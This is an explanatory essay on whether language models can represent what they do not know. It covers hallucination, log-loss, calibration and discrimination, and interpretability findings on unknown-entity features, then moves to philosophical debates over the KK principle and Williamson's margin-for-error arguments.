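# Can a predictive model represent the boundary of its own knowledge?

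## What it means for a model to represent what it does not know

A predictive model learns to assign probabilities to what comes next. The most familiar kind, the language model, learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In the process it learns many facts, but it also produces hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Whether a model can represent what it knows and what it doesn't is partly an engineering question, since a model that could do so would have a basis for answering "I don't know". Philosophers have long asked the same question about people, and psychologists have studied a version of it in animals by letting them decline difficult tests.

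In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The spread of the model's probabilities could have marked that it did not know the date. It gave three different dates in three tries, which suggests that no single date held much of the probability. There might also have been some internal trace that the name was unfamiliar, or a learned link between questions of this sort and the words "I don't know". A model could have any of these without the others, and having one does not guarantee that it affects the reply.

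### What training rewards

Training adjusts a language model so as to lower its log-loss, also called cross-entropy:

L(p̂) = E[ −log p̂(x) ]

Here x is a text from the training data, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives that text, and E is the average over texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the loss is a sum of penalties, one per token. Each penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next.

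Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on that token (using natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. Now suppose the text gives a birthday about which the model has no information, and each date is a single token. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of 5.90, whichever date the text contains. Putting 0.9 on one arbitrary date and dividing the rest evenly among the other 364 gives a loss of 0.105 if that date is right and 8.20 if it is wrong. Since the date is right only once in 365 times, the average loss is 8.18. Log-loss therefore penalizes a model for unfounded confidence, at least in the probabilities it assigns.

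A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates still produces a date rather than an admission of ignorance, because the software generates text by drawing a token from that distribution. It can produce "I don't know" only if it also gives those words some probability, which depends on how often people write such words at such a point in a text.

A base model is trained only to minimize log-loss on ordinary text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example replies, human preferences between replies, or rewards. OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward. Much of an assistant's tendency to decline questions also comes from post-training. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do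 I Know This Entity?* that the developers of Google's Gemma 2 included examples that encourage refusals. An assistant's "I don't know" may come as much from such examples as from anything the model represents about itself, and a finding about a base model need not hold for the assistant built from it.

### What "knows" can mean for a model

Many studies count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ...". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) compares this practice with philosophers' definitions of knowledge. If knowledge is true belief, the model must give the true statement high confidence relative to its rivals. The version the paper adopts also requires the model to accept what follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. If knowledge is justified true belief, the model also needs a rationale, such as sound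 reasoning or a source in the training data. A more pragmatic definition, close to reliable answering, requires the belief to lead to correct and relevant predictions most of the time.

Their example is the statement that platypuses are mammals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, agreed with it and agreed that platypuses have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Under the strict true-belief definition, the model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under the other two definitions, because it could explain the classification step by step and because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

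People also disagree about which definition to use. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers. Among the philosophers, 54% denied that present language models know anything and 11% affirmed it; among computer scientists, 31% denied it and 34% affirmed it. Some philosophers require more than a single correct reply even for belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Most experiments nevertheless score something close to reliable answering, because it is the easiest to measure. A lucky guess does not count as knowledge under any of these definitions, so a single correct date from DeepSeek-V3 would not have shown that it knew the date.

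Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p". Two principles about self-knowledge are then short to state:

- The KK principle, Kp → KKp: whoever knows something knows, or is in a position to know, that they know it.
- Negative introspection, ¬Kp → K¬Kp: whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it.

Philosophers dispute the KK principle, the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Negative introspection is the corresponding principle for ignorance, that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. The model's three wrong dates look like a failure of negative introspection, at least if its replies reflect everything it represents.

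### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a model's confidence is. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor and regulate their own processing, calls this sensitivity. A common score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

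Take three models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Confidence | Result | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 right | Yes | 0.5 |
| 90% on six, 70% on four | All six right, all four wrong | No | 1 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 of 5 right, 2 of 5 right | Yes | 0.71 |

The model that always gives 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which four answers to withhold. The model that gives 90% or 70% is overconfident on average (82% confidence for 60% accuracy), but anyone who noticed that its 70% answers were the wrong ones could discard them and keep the rest. In the last row, the model's confidence carries some information about each question and is also calibrated.

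This is why good calibration alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Kalai and colleagues borrow a comparison from the statistician Philip Dawid, who counted a weather forecaster as calibrated if it rains on a fraction t of the days with a forecast of t. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can meet that standard by forecasting 30% every day. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that knows nothing about the language and gives every possible text the same probability passes their own, weaker test of calibration. To represent that it knows one person's birthday but not another's, a model needs discrimination. It also needs calibration if people are to decide whether an answer given with 70% confidence is reliable enough to act on.

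### Information that a model contains, uses and can report

Even if DeepSeek-V3's internal states differed between names it had encountered often and names it had not, it would still be unclear whether the difference had any effect. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Eno Agolli (2026) distinguishes information that a system contains, which someone could recover by examining its internal states; information that it uses, which shapes the conclusions it reaches and keeps; and information available to its self-assessment, which shapes its judgments about whether those conclusions are justified.

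*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) gives a clear case of information that a model contains but hardly acts on. The study tested four Polish models with one-sentence questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, some famous, some real but obscure and some invented. The concentration of a network's activity before the first word of an answer separated famous names from invented ones with scores of 0.95 to 1.00. But in 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, the models declined twice and hedged once, perhaps because they had had little training in declining. The experiment also shows that familiarity with a name is a poor indicator of knowledge of the facts. Under strict grading, the largest model answered reliably for 19 of the 42 famous athletes and the smallest for none, although the familiarity signal was near its ceiling in both. Similarly, a model could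 recognise Kalai as a computer scientist without knowing his birthday.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that answer questions about images. Their hidden states distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but their answers do not reflect the difference.

Showing that a model uses its representation of what it does not know is harder than it looks. Ferrando and colleagues decomposed the activity of Gemma 2 into many simpler features and found one that responds to unknown names, which is active for "Michael Joordan" and inactive for "Michael Jordan". When they strongly amplified it in the chat version of the smallest model, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could even refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the effect, then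 copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one, so that the feature only took values that occur on ordinary inputs. The number of refusals barely changed. The feature tracks unfamiliarity, and amplifying it enough controls refusal, but neither fact shows that the model normally relies on it. The result also does not show that the model ignores unfamiliarity, because other parts of the network may carry the same information.

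Agolli cites a comparison by Orgad and colleagues of two ways to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. On one dataset, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. Some of that gap may exist because the probe learned from labelled examples, and Agolli notes that such probes transfer poorly to other datasets. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that a model can hold information about its errors that its judgments of its own answers don't reflect. In the birthday case, anyone who samples three answers can see the spread in the model's probabilities, but this doesn't show whether the model could have used that spread before replying.

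### Three senses of "boundary"

Researchers often speak of a model's knowledge boundary, but *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says the concept "remains inadequately defined". In the weakest sense, it is a confidence signal for each question, high for Einstein's birthday and low for Kalai's.

It can also mean a standing representation of one's general competence, such as being good at capitals and bad at the birthdays of academics. Liu and colleagues report a similar division in human psychology, between what people know about their own abilities and the feeling of knowing that arises during a particular task. A model that represented only its general competence might decline to give Einstein's birthday because it is poor at birthdays in general. With only the per-question signal, it would give Einstein's birthday and decline to give Kalai's, but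 would have no basis for saying which subjects it was weak in.

Formal definitions usually describe a sharp line. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside the boundary if, for at least one wording of the question, the model gives the correct answer a probability above a threshold set higher than 0.5. Li and colleagues define a narrower boundary that contains only the facts a model gets right under every wording tested, and a wider one that contains everything humans know and can express as questions and answers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, train a second system to search for questions that a model can confidently answer and questions that it cannot.

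These lines are sharp because someone has chosen a number. Suppose a question has only three possible wordings, and the model gives the correct answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.55 and 0.3 under them. With a threshold of 0.6, the model counts as having the fact, though only under one wording. If the threshold is raised to 0.9, it counts as lacking the fact, even though the model hasn't changed. An observer draws the line, and these definitions don't require the model to represent it. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the "unknown unknowns" undefined, and DeepSeek-V3's three dates seem to be an example of them. To represent what it does not know, a model would need at least a signal for each question, and that signal could be very good even if there were no exact point at which the model's knowledge stops.

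### The main views

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning to predict text teaches a base model how likely its own answer is, because a model whose confidence didn't match its accuracy could easily reduce its log-loss by correcting the mismatch. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same training teaches a model to guess, and proves a lower bound on its errors about one-off facts such as birthdays. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays is very well calibrated even though its guesses are almost always wrong.

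The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge needs a margin for error, so no one can know exactly where their own knowledge ends. Defenders of the KK principle reply that anyone who knows something is at least in a position to know that they know it. There are also arguments that self-reference and finite memory limit how complete any system's account of itself can be.

Some critics of predictive models argue that a probability alone does not distinguish chance from ignorance, since a model could assign one half both to a fair coin landing heads and to a claim it knows nothing about. Others suspect that a model that seems to recognize its limits is only judging how hard the question is, just as a stranger could tell that an obscure academic's birthday is hard to know. Researchers who accept that models represent something about their own ignorance still disagree about how much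 this affects the models' answers.

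## The argument that no one can know exactly where their knowledge ends

Timothy Williamson's case against the KK principle is part of a larger argument that people don't have guaranteed access to their own minds. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are in it. *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge* (De Florio and Fano, 2020) gives the example of having beer in the refrigerator, which isn't luminous because a person may have forgotten whether there is any and have to look. Williamson argues that even headaches and feelings of cold aren't luminous, although it seems that anyone with a headache need only consider the matter to know they have one. He holds that any exceptions are trivial, such as conditions that never obtain. People gain and lose knowledge gradually, as they do headaches and feelings of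 cold, so he concludes that someone can know something without being in a position to know that they know it.

### Slowly ceasing to feel cold

Suppose a woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing cold, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. The change is so slow that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. If the morning lasts six hours, it contains 21.6 million of these steps. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four statements, which in plain words are:

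- **Beginning:** at dawn she feels cold.
- **End:** at noon she does not feel cold.
- **Luminosity:** if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- **Margin for error:** if she knows at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold one millisecond later.

She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows at dawn that she feels cold. The margin for error then implies that she feels cold a millisecond later. By luminosity she knows that too, so she also feels cold a millisecond after that. Repeating these steps 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the description of the morning.

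The statements about dawn and noon are part of the example's setup, so we have to reject either luminosity or the margin for error. Williamson rejects luminosity. At the last moment she feels cold, then, she can't know that she does, because a millisecond later she no longer feels cold.

The argument resembles the old paradox in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair isn't bald either. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker warns that people's intuitions about vague words and tiny steps are unreliable, and that a defender of luminosity could reject the margin premise if its only support were its intuitive appeal. Williamson points out that his premise, unlike the one about hairs, doesn't form a chain by itself. It goes from *knowing* that one feels cold to feeling cold, and only luminosity leads back to knowing. But Weatherson objects in *Luminous Margins* (2004)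 that this shows only that the premise isn't paradoxical, which is no reason to accept it.

Williamson's positive reason is that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. In Srinivasan's example, a person looks out of the window and correctly believes it is raining, but what they see is a picture of rain on a screen that a prankster has put up outside. They don't know it is raining, because they would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, if the woman would still believe she felt cold a millisecond after the feeling ended, her belief at the last cold moment is too close to an error to be knowledge.

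Much of the later debate is about a gap between safety and the margin premise. As Berker points out, safety rules out knowledge only when there is a *false belief* in some similar case. The margin premise is stronger, because it rules out knowledge whenever the thing believed is *false* in the next case, whether or not anyone believes it there. If the woman's belief ended exactly when the feeling did, it would be safe right up to the end.

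### The distant tree

A second argument in the same book is directly against the KK principle. Mr Magoo, who has poor eyesight, looks at a distant tree that is 510 cm tall. He can't tell its height to the nearest centimetre, but he can see that it isn't 10 cm tall.

Write h₁₀ for "the tree is 10 cm tall", and so on for other heights. The margin for error is now a rule about his eyesight: if the tree is i+1 cm tall, he does not know that it isn't i cm tall. Magoo is aware of his limitations, so he knows this rule. The argument also assumes closure, which means that he knows whatever follows from things he knows. Then:

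1. K¬h₁₀. He knows that the tree is not 10 cm tall.
2. KK¬h₁₀. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows that if the tree were 11 cm tall, he would *not* know that it isn't 10 cm tall.
4. K¬h₁₁. From the previous two steps he can deduce that the tree is not 11 cm tall, so by closure he knows it.

The same steps take him from 11 to 12, from 12 to 13, and after 500 rounds to K¬h₅₁₀, meaning that he knows the tree is not 510 cm tall. But the tree is 510 cm tall, and nobody can know something false.

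Williamson concludes that the KK principle is false. One could instead deny that Magoo knows how limited his eyesight is, but someone could tell him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* lists two more drastic responses, that no true belief is knowledge or that every true belief is. If every true belief were knowledge, a lucky guess that the tree is not 509 cm tall would be knowledge, and the margin rule would be false.

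Even if the KK principle is false, Magoo may well know that he knows that the tree is taller than 10 cm. He could have several layers of "he knows that" about the tree not being 10 cm tall, but the derivation limits how many. Each round uses up one layer, and 500 layers would be enough to reach the contradiction, so he must have fewer than 500 (assuming he knows his own limits to the same depth). If his eyesight can't separate heights 50 cm apart, each round covers 50 cm and he must have fewer than 10. The KK principle fails because it implies that the layers never run out.

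In *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, Dokic and Égré (2009) say that the argument treats two kinds of knowledge as one. Magoo knows by sight that the tree is not 10 cm tall, but he concludes that it is not 11 cm tall by reasoning about his own knowledge. If the margin rule covers only what he knows by sight, he can't apply it to that conclusion, so his reasoning can't continue to greater heights. This makes the margin rule compatible with the KK principle. But all his reasoning rests on one blurred look at the tree, and it would be odd if his conclusions could be more exact than that look.

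### The unmarked clock

Philosophers already had examples of people who know things without any sign that they do. In one, an unconfident student correctly answers questions on English history but thinks the answers are guesses, because the student has entirely forgotten the lessons they came from. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, says the student may well know the answers. But he admits that anyone who thinks knowledge requires consciously accessible reasons will disagree, so he gives an example that avoids this dispute.

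In a simple example, a viewer looks from some distance at a clock with a blank dial and one hand. The hand can point to 720 positions, one for each minute in twelve hours, and the viewer can't rule out positions within five steps of the true one. When the hand is at 4:00, the most the viewer can learn by looking is that it is between 3:55 and 4:05, which leaves 11 positions open. At 4:01, the viewer could learn only that it was between 3:56 and 4:06, and at 3:59, only that it was between 3:54 and 4:04. So 4:00 is the only position at which the viewer could know by looking that the hand is between 3:55 and 4:05. If the 11 positions are equally likely given what the viewer can see, the chance that the viewer knows this is 1 in 11, or about 9%, even though the viewer does know it.

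With a margin of h positions on each side, the probability is 1/(2h + 1). Dividing the dial more finely without improving the viewer's eyesight increases h, so the probability can be made arbitrarily low. If the dial has a position for every second, a five-minute margin is 300 positions and the probability is 1 in 601. Williamson calls this "improbable knowing". It goes further than a failure of the KK principle, because the viewer knows something even though their evidence makes it almost certain that they don't know it. Williamson counts everything the viewer knows as their evidence, but a different notion of evidence would give the same kind of result if it also left several positions open.

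These low probabilities belong to the most precise thing the viewer knows. A vaguer claim about the same clock does much better:

| Claim about the hand | Positions at which the viewer would know it | Chance, at 4:00, that the viewer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Between 3:55 and 4:05 | 4:00 only | 1 in 11 |
| Between 3:53 and 4:07 | 3:58 to 4:02 | 5 in 11 |
| Between 3:50 and 4:10 | 3:55 to 4:05 | 11 in 11 |

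At 4:00 the viewer knows that the hand is between 3:50 and 4:10, and also knows that they know it. Widening the range by five minutes on each side adds one more layer of knowledge.

The example unrealistically assumes that the viewer knows exactly how good their own eyesight is. Williamson considers a viewer who is unsure of this, and assumes that the margin is equally likely to be larger or smaller than its true value. The probability that the viewer knows the most precise thing they know is then at most one half. This result is much weaker than 1 in 601, but the KK principle still fails.

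Williamson's later paper *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* proves that the failure doesn't depend on the details of the clock. It occurs in every model that treats all positions of the hand alike and meets two conditions. Looking must rule out some positions but not every slight turn of the hand, and a smaller turn must never be easier to detect than a larger one. The models even allow for viewers who judge angles better near 6 and 12 o'clock than near 3 and 9.

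Even if each position of the hand must produce a different image in the viewer's brain, so that the viewer has exact information about the position, Williamson argues that the viewer would still have to read the image. A person's body likewise carries exact information about its blood pressure, but the person has to measure it to find out. Agolli draws the same distinction for AI systems, between information a system contains and information available to its self-assessment.

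*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that such arguments misunderstand how ideal agents make errors. Philosophers usually assume that ideal agents make random errors but not systematic ones, and the puzzle violates this assumption. If that is right, we can learn little about ideal reasoners from the puzzle, but we might still learn something about trained networks or people with ordinary eyesight, since neither are ideal.

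### Three objections to the safety premise

Weatherson accepts that knowledge must be safe but thinks Williamson uses the wrong version of safety. Suppose Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. His answer is right, but he doesn't know that it is 438. If safety required only that *what he believes* be true in all similar cases, his guess would be safe, because the sum is true in every case. Weatherson instead requires that *the belief itself* be true in all similar cases. He identifies the belief with a state of Mr Davis's brain. Mr Davis is bad at carrying hundreds, so that same state could easily have been the belief that the answer is 338. His guess is therefore unsafe and doesn't count as knowledge.

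Now suppose that Mr Davis's feeling of cold and his belief that he feels cold are the same brain state. The belief then ends when the feeling does, so there is no similar case in which he believes he feels cold and is wrong. His belief is therefore safe until the last moment he feels cold, the margin premise is false for him, and feeling cold could be luminous. Weatherson claims to have shown only that people might work like this, not that they do.

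Weatherson acknowledges that this defence doesn't extend to knowledge. Knowing where to buy the best Guinness can't be the same state as believing that one knows, because people often believe they know things they don't. (Confident errors by language models suggest the same about them.) He therefore rejects Williamson's general conclusion about luminosity but accepts his conclusion about the KK principle.

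Other critics deny that knowledge has to be safe. In the best-known example, from Neta and Rohrbaugh, someone pours a glass of pure water and drinks it beside a person who has just won the lottery. That person nearly lost, and if they had, they would have spitefully added a tasteless poison to the water. The drinker would then have believed, falsely, that it was pure. Neta and Rohrbaugh think the drinker still knows the water is pure, even though the belief could easily have been false.

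Berker, who disagrees with Williamson about luminosity, finds examples of this kind unconvincing. He thinks that in each one, either it is far from clear that the person knows or it is far from clear that the two cases are similar enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the margin premise has some support even without safety. If the woman will no longer feel cold a millisecond from now, and she can't detect any change between the two moments, it is hard to see how she could know that she feels cold now. So the poisoned water example weakens the argument from safety but doesn't remove the difficulty about small differences.

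De Florio and Fano argue that both of Williamson's arguments fail for scientific measurement, because scientists measure their errors. An experimenter with a measuring rod records a stick's length as n ± j units, not exactly n, where j is the known resolution of the rod. In their version of the tree argument, the experimenter knows that the stick's length is not 0 ± j, and the KK principle leads to the conclusion that it isn't exactly j. The argument stops there, because the next step has to start from a statement with a margin, and this conclusion has none. They reply to the cold morning argument that, in an experiment, a situation counts as cold if most subjects judge it cold most of the time, which leaves no buffer zone between cold and not cold. They describe their conclusion as modest, because they have shown only that arguments of this form fail to rule out luminosity in science, not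 that anything in science is luminous.

But knowing the size of one's error may not be enough to save the KK principle. In *Margins and Errors*, Weatherson considers a digital scale whose user has carefully established that its margin of error is 10 g. An object has a mass of 830 g, and the scale reads 834 g. On the account he finds most plausible, the most the user can know is that the mass is between 820 and 848 g. The most they can know that they know is that it is between 810 and 858 g, and with one more layer the range is 800 to 868 g. Each extra layer widens the range by 10 g on either side, even though the user knows the margin precisely.

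De Florio and Fano could answer that Weatherson is describing what a person knows, whereas they take scientific knowledge to be a true and justified statement, not a state of mind. To that extent, the two sides use the word "knowledge" differently. For a language model, the counterpart of measured error is calibration, which, like measured error, doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right.

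### Srinivasan's version

Srinivasan fills the gap between safety and the margin premise with an empirical claim about people. If a person believes something in one situation, they have some disposition to believe it in any very similar situation. For example, someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999. Even if the woman's belief ends exactly when her feeling of cold does, it is unsafe if she was disposed to go on believing for another millisecond, because there is then a very similar possible case in which she does so and is wrong.

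The argument then depends on which situations count as very similar. Williamson offers no independent test for this, and he accepts that judging similarity partly depends on judging who knows what. Srinivasan grants that a determined defender of luminosity can deny that two moments a millisecond apart are similar, though she thinks this would be perverse.

She also gives a version of the argument based on degrees of confidence, for people who think that anyone paying careful attention must believe they feel cold exactly when they do. In this version, a person knows something only if they are not almost as confident of it in a similar case where it is false. It also assumes that people's confidence differs only slightly between very similar situations. Even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, a millisecond later she is still almost confident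 enough to believe it, though she no longer feels cold.

Berker objects that this sets the standard too high. He imagines someone whose confidence that they feel cold rises and falls exactly with how cold they feel, and who stops believing it exactly when they stop feeling cold. He suggests that no one could be more reliable than this person. Srinivasan replies with the example of Henry, who watches a glass fill with water. Henry's confidence that the glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full, and he believes it once his confidence reaches 50%. His belief starts at exactly the right moment, but he is not a perfect judge, because when the glass is obviously only a fifth full, he is 20% confident that it is at least half full.

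Henrietta is a harder case for Srinivasan. She watches a glass drain, and her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until shortly before that point, then climbs steeply. She is 79% confident just before the glass is half empty and 80% confident, which for her is enough for belief, when it becomes half empty. Srinivasan thinks there is reason to deny that Henrietta knows it at that moment, because someone 79% confident of a falsehood would sometimes act on it. Readers who think Henrietta does know should reject the confidence version, and with it the argument against people whose beliefs about their feelings must match those feelings. The simpler version, which uses outright belief, would still apply to everyone else.

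Srinivasan doesn't claim that luminosity is impossible. If Henrietta's confidence jumped from 0% to 80% at exactly the right point, she would know that the glass was half empty whenever it was. Berker himself notes that physical systems rarely behave so abruptly.

### A graded series of questions

Whether Srinivasan's assumption holds for a neural network is an empirical question. In an illustration with invented numbers, someone asks a language model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, in order from the most famous to the least. The model reliably gives the right date for the first 500 and never for the rest. It also reports its confidence that it knows each date, which falls by 0.1 percentage points from each person to the next, reaching 50% for person 500 and 49.9% for person 501. A user who accepted only the dates with at least 50% confidence would get every right date and no wrong ones,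 so the model's discrimination, in the sense used earlier, is perfect.

On the confidence version of the argument, the model still doesn't know that it knows person 500's birthday, because it is almost as confident about person 501, whose birthday it doesn't know. How many people this affects depends on what counts as a slight difference. If people up to 20 places apart count as similar, and a drop of two percentage points counts as slight, it affects persons 481 to 500. The argument gives no reason to deny that the model could know that it knows the other 480 birthdays. By the same reasoning, the model doesn't know that it doesn't know the birthdays of the first few people after person 500.

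The model in this example is like Henry, since it is only 60% confident about person 400 although it always gets such people right. This makes it badly calibrated. A model with perfect calibration and perfect discrimination would be 100% confident about the first 500 people and 0% confident about the others, and a jump like that would restore luminosity. If confidence changes gradually across the line, the model's calibration, discrimination or both must be imperfect.

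A real model's confidence might not change so smoothly from one question to the next. A small change in a network's internal numbers usually makes a small change in its output, but two questions that look alike to a person may not produce similar internal numbers. For example, one obscure academic's birthday may appear many times in the training text and another's not at all, and the model's confidence could then jump between them. Researchers could test for this by asking each question in a graded series many times and recording how often the model replies that it knows the answer. That frequency would directly measure the disposition that Srinivasan can only assume in people.

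Berker worries that such a strict standard for knowledge leads to scepticism. Srinivasan answers that even Henry, who is a poor judge, sometimes knows that the glass is at least half full. The argument rules out self-knowledge only in cases very close to the boundary of what someone knows. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but this doesn't look like such a case, since the model seems to have had almost no information about the date. If the model couldn't detect that, Williamson's argument doesn't explain why.

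## The argument that whoever knows can know that they know

The KK principle is unpopular today, but the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka counted Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Spinoza among its supporters. Several philosophers have defended it since Williamson attacked it. They have to find a fault in his tree argument, which concludes that Mr Magoo, after one blurred look at a tree 510 cm tall, knows that it isn't 510 cm tall.

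### Evidence that closes the question

Hintikka argued for the principle in 1962 and clarified the argument in 1970. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, evidence for a claim is conclusive if nothing a person discovers later could give them a reason to stop believing the claim. Suppose a chemist has evidence that a sample contains arsenic, but the evidence leaves open the possibility that she doesn't know this. Further inquiry could reveal that she doesn't, which would give her a reason to stop believing it, since Hintikka assumes that people shouldn't believe what they don't know. Her evidence therefore isn't conclusive. Conclusive evidence must rule out that possibility, which allows her to know that she knows.

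Hintikka claimed the KK principle only for a strong concept of knowledge that requires conclusive evidence. In everyday speech, people say that animals and small children know things, although they have no concept of knowledge and so can't know that they know. Hintikka didn't recommend the strong concept. Following Karl Popper, he thought inquiry should stay open, and he called evidence that makes further inquiry pointless a "discussion stopper". But he thought many philosophers used the strong concept, and the KK principle helped to show how much they were demanding.

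On this concept of knowledge, the tree argument fails at its first step, because Magoo doesn't even know that the tree isn't 10 cm tall. He might later learn that he had been looking at a picture. But by that standard, hardly anyone knows anything about the world around them.

### Internalists and reliabilists

Internalists about knowledge hold that people can find out by introspection and reflection whether their true beliefs meet the further condition for knowledge, such as resting on good reasons. They have a natural reason to accept the KK principle, because someone who has good reasons can find this out by reflecting. Externalists hold that the condition may depend on facts a person can't discover in this way. The best-known externalists are reliabilists, who hold that knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. The unconfident history student of the previous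 section may have a reliable memory and no idea that it is reliable. A reliabilist can say that the student knows the answers but has no way of knowing that they know them.

Internalists and externalists don't have to take their usual positions here. An internalist can accept Williamson's view that people don't always have access to their own mental states, and an externalist can require people to know something about the process behind their beliefs. Alvin Goldman came close to requiring this in 1967, when he held that people who know something by inference must correctly reconstruct the important links between the fact and their belief. Someone who infers from wet pavement that it rained would know this only if they had roughly the right idea of how the pavement got wet.

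Several of the recent defences accept that knowledge depends on reliability and try to show that the KK principle is true anyway.

### Sentences that nobody would say

It would be odd to say "It is raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is." Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, follow Daniel Greco and others in treating this oddness as a point in favour of KK. If the principle is false, some people know that it is raining without being in a position to know that they know it. They would seem to be justified in saying the sentence, which makes it hard to explain why it sounds incoherent.

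In *Abominable KK Failures*, Dorst derives an even stranger sentence. He imagines an unconfident student who knows that Padua is in Italy but can't know that she knows it. He assumes that if KK can fail at all, it can fail for someone who is certain of exactly the things she is in a position to know. He also assumes that a person who is certain of one thing and leaves another open is certain that if the second is true, so is the first. For example, someone who is sure it will rain but unsure whether it will be cold is sure that if it is cold, it will rain.

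The student is certain that Padua is in Italy (p), but not certain that she knows it (Kp). Say she gives a probability of 0.2 to not knowing it. Because she has no doubt that Padua is in Italy, it is in Italy in all the cases that make up this 0.2:

C(p | ¬Kp) = C(p and ¬Kp) / C(¬Kp) = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1

Here C is her degree of confidence. She is therefore certain, and so in a position to know, that if she doesn't know that Padua is in Italy, it is in Italy. She should even accept a bet that pays her one cent if Padua is in Italy and costs her a dollar if it isn't, but is cancelled if she knows that it is in Italy. But she could win the cent only if taking the bet had been irrational.

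"Even if Jim doesn't know it, Padua is in Italy" sounds fine, but "Even if I don't know it, Padua is in Italy" sounds bad. Dorst concludes that the second sentence sounds bad because no speaker can know it, and he shows that the KK principle would explain why.

Hawthorne and Isaacs (2023), in *Infelicitous Conditionals and KK*, reply that plausible rules of thumb explain the oddity without KK, and that Dorst's tools predict poorly which conditionals sound bad. Williamson compares the sentence about rain with the order "Stand to attention!" followed by the speaker's admission that they don't know whether they have the authority to give it. That is odd too, though people with authority aren't always in a position to know that they have it. Anyone who relies on these arguments from language also still has to say which premise of the tree argument is false and why it seemed true.

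### Finding out what one knows by looking at the world

Das and Salow do identify a mistake. They start from the philosopher Gareth Evans's remark that, to answer whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must consider the same facts he would use to answer whether there will be one. They suggest that people can often learn what they know in a similar way, by following the rule "If p, believe that you know that p." For example, someone deciding whether to pack an address book for a holiday might go through their friends' addresses one by one and conclude that they know where everyone lives. A person who applies the rule to something they know always reaches a true conclusion.

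But a true conclusion could still be unsafe. In their version of the example, Magoo could easily make the same judgment about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. If a tree is 100 inches tall, the most he can know is that it is at least 95. He applies the rule and believes he knows this. If the tree had been 98 inches tall, he could easily have believed the same thing, and he would have been wrong, because the most he could then have known is that it was at least 93.

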